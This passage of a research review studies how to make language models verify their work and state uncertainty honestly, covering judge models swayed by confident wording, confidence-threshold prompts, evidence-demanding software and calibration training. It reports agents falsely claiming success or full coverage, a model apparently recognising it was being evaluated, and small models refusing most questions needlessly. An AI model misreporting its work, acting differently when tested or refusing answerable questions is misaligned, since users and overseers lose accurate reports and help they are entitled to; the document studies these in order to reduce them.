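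Confident wording may itself sway a judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive language in mathematics solutions swayed all 14 judges tested, often leading them to give wrong solutions higher scores. GPT-4o was swayed least, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that making one candidate answer sound more confident shifted the probability of a verdict by 0 to 2 points under one judging procedure and by 8 to 14 points under another. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested models that answer questions instead of judging, and found that phrasing a false note assertively instead of tentatively raised one model's error rate by 16 points, or by 27 when the note also gave a reason.

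*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies agents that claim success after failing a customer-service task. Five judge models were poor at telling these cases from real successes, with an AUC of at most 0.65. They also rated failed conversations as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. An admission is good evidence of failure, so this difference alone doesn't show that confident wording fooled the judges. Stronger evidence comes from a preliminary test, in which rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed roughly 20% to 25% of verdicts.

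In Li's randomised test, however, agents' final messages had no measurable effect. Three judges assessed code changes alone, with the agent's final message, or with the same agent's message about a different problem. Adding the agent's own message changed the share of failed code the judges accepted by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, all within chance. The test used the messages agents normally write, and the judges could inspect the code. Persuasive wording may have more effect when it is stronger or when a judge has little other evidence.

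The safest approach is to hide each reply's original wording from the judge. One model can reduce the reply to plain claims, such as "the agent added up the rows", and a second model, acting as the judge, can compare each claim with the log without being given the prompt that produced the reply.

Judges are also a poor substitute for a program that marks answers. Even without a message from the agent, Li's three judges accepted a median of 66%, 66% and 40% of failed code changes, and they accepted more from stronger agents. On retail customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Sol favoured one agent over another by 17.8 points, although it had done 9 points worse. The judge often rejected the stronger agent's successful conversations for breaking a rule that didn't count towards the official score.

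### Can readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

A reply can be useful even when its answer is wrong, if it helps the reader notice the mistake. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this error verifiability. A rater first judges whether an answer is right without seeing an explanation. A rater then judges it with the explanation. The score averages four shares:

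v_bal = (A + B + C + D) / 4

Each letter is the share of correct judgements made with the explanation, for one group of answers:

- **A:** wrong answers that the first judgement accepted
- **B:** wrong answers that it rejected
- **C:** right answers that it rejected
- **D:** right answers that it accepted

If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time. But that rater scores 0 in the first two groups and 1 in the others, so v_bal is 0.5, the same as guessing.

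Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through training. Accuracy on school mathematics rose by as much as 56 points, but v_bal changed little. For one model, preference training reduced the first share, A, from 0.717 to 0.602. The researchers suggest that the training made explanations of wrong answers more convincing. That is plausible, but a more accurate model also makes different mistakes, which may be harder to spot however it explains them.

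Most of these results come from model raters. In a study, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one, a difference well within chance. The students and the model raters agreed only moderately.

New information helped, but changing the style of the explanation didn't reliably do so. Neither did adding hedges to the answers in which the model had least confidence, which worked no better than hedging every answer. For mathematics, comparing the answer with the model's other attempts and pointing out disagreements raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones raised it by 0.026 to 0.086.

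The same measure can show whether a request for accuracy makes mistakes harder to notice. In the worked example, 170 tasks have wrong answers in both the neutral and the "be accurate" arms. The experimenter selects the tasks where the wrong answer is the same in both arms, to avoid comparing different mistakes. Each reader then sees one of the two replies, and the experimenter counts how often readers accept each version. Readers also need to judge some right answers, because otherwise a reply that makes them reject everything would look helpful.

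### Other ways the test can fail

If the model already checks every total in the neutral arm, a request for accuracy can't make it check more. Likewise, stated confidence can't rise if it is already at its maximum. A short pilot should find tasks that the model gets wrong perhaps a fifth to a half of the time, so that both measures have room to rise.

A model that suspects a planted error may check more carefully in every arm of the test, which would hide the effect of the request. Kaplan found no sign that recognisably test-like questions had distorted the results, but couldn't rule it out. Kaplan also notes that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Using ordinary-looking files and errors that people actually make should reduce this problem. Starting a new conversation for each task should also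 help, because the model then can't learn how common the errors are.

A model could add up 40 rows in hidden reasoning, in which case the log would show no tool call and an honest claim to have checked would look false. The experimenter can reduce this risk by putting the facts needed for a check in a separate file that the model must open with a tool. For openly available models, tracking the probability of the answer gives some further evidence. If the model could have done the check in hidden reasoning, the right label for its claim is "unconfirmed" rather than "false".

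The effort setting can also hide an effect. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on increasing shares of harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers barely changed until the share reached 90%, but they shifted steadily with reasoning off. Requests for accuracy may work differently, but this result is a good reason to run the main arms at more than one effort level.

Pointless tool calls, which the toy reward favoured, can fool judges too. In another of Advani's tests, judges tended to treat longer sequences of actions as evidence of success, even when the agent had only read data and never made the requested change. Repeating each check on both versions of a task identifies the pointless ones, but it can't show whether the model used the result of a useful one. To test that, the experimenter has to count how often the final answer took the error into account in runs where the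 check exposed it.

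## Getting real checking by prompt, tool and training

Some remedies lead a model to do more useful work, while others only make its stated confidence more accurate, which still helps a reader decide which answers to check. The table lists the remedies by who can use them.

| Remedy | Who can use it | Improves the work? | Improves the report? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named check, source and trace | Any user | Often | Partly, since the user can test the trace | Time to write it, longer runs |
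| Stated price for errors | Any user | No | Partly, through fewer guesses | Needless refusals |
| Prompt for honest uncertainty | Any user or app builder | No | Yes | Hedges on some right answers |
| Program that demands evidence | People who build software around a model | Yes | Yes | Longer runs, redundant checks |
| Training | Model developers | Depends on the method | Usually | Computing, questions with known answers |

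### Rewriting a request for accuracy

A user with an expenses file might write: "How much did we spend on travel in March? Please be very accurate." This version is more likely to get the total checked:

> Open the expenses file and add up the March travel rows yourself. Then open the March bank statement and compare the two totals. If they differ, list the payments that appear in only one of the files. Give me both totals and the numbers of the rows you added. If you can't find or read something, tell me what is missing instead of estimating it.

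The first sentence replaces "very accurate" with a specific check, so the model doesn't have to work out what accuracy requires here. The bank statement gives the model a source to consult, and it would reveal a payment that nobody had entered, which adding up the same rows twice would not. The comparison can turn up a mismatch, and the request specifies what to do if it does. The totals and row numbers show the work, so the user can check a few of them against the file in a minute. The last sentence gives the model an acceptable reply when it can't finish the job.

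A trace doesn't prove the model did the work. In OverclaimBench, the prompt asked agents to describe the scope of their review, and many descriptions were false. It helps to ask for details that are hard to produce without doing the work, such as row numbers or exact quotations, and then to check some of them.

The evidence that procedural requests help is encouraging but incomplete. Agents that Smyth and colleagues told to use subagents read more files and found more defects, and Romanov and Niederer's step-by-step follow-up corrected most of Claude's wrong answers. But when the chemistry researchers told their model to consider two possible products and look for errors, it used more words of doubt but was hardly more accurate. None of these tests compared the procedure with a plain request to be accurate, and no published experiment seems to have compared the two on the same tasks by counting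 right answers and useful checks.

### Stating the price of a wrong answer

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a different rule in the prompt. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, then:

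expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 70% chance, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and it should abstain. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

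The proposal is for benchmarks, but any user can add such a rule to a question. The rule can reduce guessing, but it doesn't give the model new knowledge or specify a check for it to perform.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the rule on four then-frontier models, using 4,326 short factual questions. They stated it in an equivalent form that rewards abstaining instead of penalising errors. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

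The same study tested a simple procedure in which software collected two separate answers to each question, had the same model judge whether they agreed, and withheld the answer if they didn't. The table shows the average score per question when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, which equals the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Plain question | Rule stated | Two answers compared | Both |
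|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The stated rule helped every model. The procedure helped Gemini and GPT-5 more than the rule did, and helped the other two about as much. This is indirect evidence that a procedure can do more than a statement of the stakes, although here software ran the procedure and the model didn't have to follow it.

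Comparing answers removed mainly wrong ones, but also some right ones. Without a stated rule, Gemini's share of right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Comparing also takes three model calls instead of one. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who judge their models by accuracy alone have a reason to reject such methods, even when they prevent many errors.

Small models may not follow the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When the prompt also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that extra instruction and by 5.5 points without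 it.

Abstention had little room to rise from such high rates. But four other models, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions in the same format, also barely responded to the threshold. Their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. The models were evidently reacting to being offered a particular reply, not to the threshold.

Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right and asked whether to give it under a set confidence threshold. A model should give an answer with an 80% chance of being right if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%. The models' tendency to give the answer hardly changed with the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly. Two of the models gave some weight to their own view of the answer, so the test doesn't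 completely separate poor self-knowledge from failure to follow the threshold.

Naming "I abstain" as a possible reply also led to many needless refusals. One version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, but when it had to answer those 483, it got 32% right. It had withheld about 155 right answers and 328 wrong ones. Larger models can also be too cautious. Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions although the threshold was 10%.

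The wording matters too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. When the researchers tried 20 paraphrases, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100% with 13 of them. Anyone who uses a stated threshold should therefore try two or three values on questions with known answers and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

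### Asking for honest uncertainty

A prompt can also tell the model to sound only as sure as it is. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested such prompts on ten question sets with 16 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and versions of Llama and Qwen. A judge model split each reply into claims and scored how decisive each one sounded, from 0 to 1. To measure internal confidence, the researchers sampled 20 more replies and counted how many supported each claim.

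faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model states flatly that there are 79 days between two dates (decisiveness 1), and 12 of the 20 other replies agree (confidence 0.6). The reply scores 0.6. "There are probably 79 days" (decisiveness perhaps 0.7) would score 0.9, even though the correct number is 80.

The final score gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. Without special instructions, the models averaged from 0.36 to 0.54. Generic instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages only to 0.50 to 0.62, even when the researchers chose the best wording for each model and set of questions. The four wordings they tried worked about equally well.

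MetaFaith uses longer prompts, which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from a template. The best-performing kind describes the model as highly aware of its own certainty and gives examples of hedging. These prompts raised average scores by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over a basic one. The headline gain of 61% is also a best case. Human readers preferred MetaFaith replies to those from the basic instruction 83% of the time.

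MetaFaith's description of self-awareness contributed less than the method's name suggests. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the basic instruction and 0.75 with MetaFaith. When Liu and colleagues removed the description but kept the guidance on hedging, the model still scored 0.68 to 0.69. A user could probably get much of the benefit by listing a few phrases for different levels of doubt.

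Accuracy stayed about the same, so MetaFaith improves only how the model reports its confidence. It can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently. If all 20 replies give 79 days, "There are certainly 79 days" gets a perfect score even if that is wrong. More reflection doesn't necessarily make the wording more honest. When a different prompt had GPT-4o mini set out facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence, the model's score on the trivia questions fell from 0.57 to 0.21.

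### Making software demand the evidence

A model can skip a check that a prompt asks for, but the software around it can block an answer until there is evidence for it. In Bronder's puzzles, an automatic rule fetched the missing value after each unsupported claim, and the model then corrected every wrong answer.

A rule for the expenses question would require the March travel rows and the bank statement. Before the user sees the reply, a program checks the log for tool results that contain both. If the statement is missing, the program either fetches it or returns the reply to the model with the name of the missing file. This improves the work, because the statement can change the answer, and the report, because the program stops any reply that claims a comparison without the files to support it. The program can't ensure that the model reads the statement carefully, so it should also recalculate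 the totals where possible.

New information helps more than asking the model again, because a model can repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 factual questions wrong. In 20 cases, it learned a false fact and gives the same wrong answer every time. In the other 10, it guesses, and its answers vary. Asking twice and comparing the answers can expose at most the 10 guesses, while a reliable reference work could expose all 30 errors. A second attempt is more useful for a calculation, because the question already contains all the information the model needs.

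Even with search, a model sometimes needs to say it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that when a search finds nothing useful, a scoring system that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing. A rule that demands evidence should therefore also allow a reply such as "the bank statement isn't in the folder".

Software can apply a confidence threshold more consistently than the small models did. Moon had each model judge whether its own answers were right and used questions with known answers to turn those judgements into probabilities. A program then withheld every answer whose probability was below the threshold.

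| Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

The program responded to the threshold as intended, but setting up the conversion required questions with known answers that resembled the ones the program would face. When Moon set it up on one trivia collection and used it on another, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by declining every question. When Moon swapped the two collections, the program was too cautious.

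All such rules depend on somebody knowing in advance what evidence an answer needs, which is easy for an expenses total but hard for an open research question. They also make runs longer, and a rule that requires the same check every time will often require one that can't change the answer. It makes sense to reserve strict rules for claims where an error would do serious harm.

### Training models to check and to report doubt

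Developers already address these points in written norms. In its constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, Anthropic asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, to work carefully even if nobody will check, and to be honest about what it did and didn't do. In its Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to express uncertainty where appropriate and either do their best or make clear where they are falling short.

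OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers. Such norms also describe how developers want models to behave, which models don't always do. In OverclaimBench, Claude and GPT models both made many false claims of full coverage.

Training a model to state its confidence can change how it works. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on school mathematics. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and used the share that were right as the confidence label. The model then learned to state that number after its answer. The training included no examples of checking and didn't directly reward right answers.

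After training, Llama 3.2 3B checked its work in 20% of its replies, up from under 1.5%. It did so mostly when its confidence was low, which is when a check is most useful. On new school problems, its calibration error fell from 0.207 to 0.057 and its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. Its accuracy also rose from 41.2% to 56.6% on harder mathematics that it had not trained on, and from 65.4% to 69.5% on science questions. The other model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, gained much less on the harder mathematics (from 55.0% to 56.4%) but slightly more on science (from 52.1% to 56.8%).

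When the researchers assigned the confidence labels at random, accuracy on the school problems was 2.1 points lower than with the right labels, so most of that gain depended on learning when confidence should be low. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added checks themselves. Replies also became longer. Those with the lowest confidence were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's, and some repeated themselves in loops.

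Confidence scores can also show where a second attempt is worthwhile. Jang and colleagues told the model to try a different approach on 226 school problems where it had stated a confidence of 30% or less, and it got about 106 more of them right. They didn't test second attempts on the other problems for comparison. A general request to double-check puts right answers at risk, as the chemistry experiment showed, and limiting the request to doubtful answers puts far fewer at risk.

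Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models directly to check their own work. They gave three small Qwen2.5 models their own solutions to mathematics problems, half right and half wrong, and rewarded them only for correctly judging which were right. Other copies of the models received the usual reward for solving the problems. The table gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

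| Model size | Accuracy, rewarded for solving | Accuracy, rewarded for judging | Tokens, rewarded for solving | Tokens, rewarded for judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models that learned only to judge solved about as many problems as the others and wrote much less text. They also recovered better when the researchers planted mistakes in partly finished reasoning. Better problem-solving doesn't automatically make a model better at finding its own errors. Training the smallest model to judge raised its accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to solve problems left that accuracy almost unchanged at 46.0%.

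Alternating between the two rewards produced the best average for the smallest and largest models (22.7% and 40.3%), but it required extra computing. All the tests were on mathematics, with models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the method might not work as well in other subjects or with larger models.

One of these experiments lengthened the models' reasoning and the other shortened it, but both made the models better at handling doubtful or faulty work. A developer who rewarded only phrases such as "let me double-check" could easily get longer replies without that benefit.

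Other training improves only the confidence a model states, not its answers. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They measured how often answers at each level of agreement were right, then trained the models to state that figure as their confidence. In a test on three kinds of question that appeared in training, GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error fell from 0.41–0.75 to 0.04–0.08, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

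The improvement carried over to some new subjects but not all. After training on all three kinds of question, GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.18 in medicine and from 0.33 to 0.20 in law. On questions about common misconceptions, the error rose from 0.10 to 0.18, although the scores separated right from wrong answers better.

Accurate confidence scores on one kind of test also don't guarantee that a model has a general sense of what it knows. Training a model to rate its confidence in single answers didn't reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on the choice didn't help with the ratings. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on both tasks together, its calibration error in medicine and law fell further, to 0.15 in each.

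Training can also target stated thresholds, though with mixed results so far. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents one method and reports that an earlier one failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule equivalent to Kalai's and points out that the rule favors abstaining when the model is unsure but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately.

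Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Both versions were still fragile, answering about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold when the prompt also told them to keep their replies to a few words.
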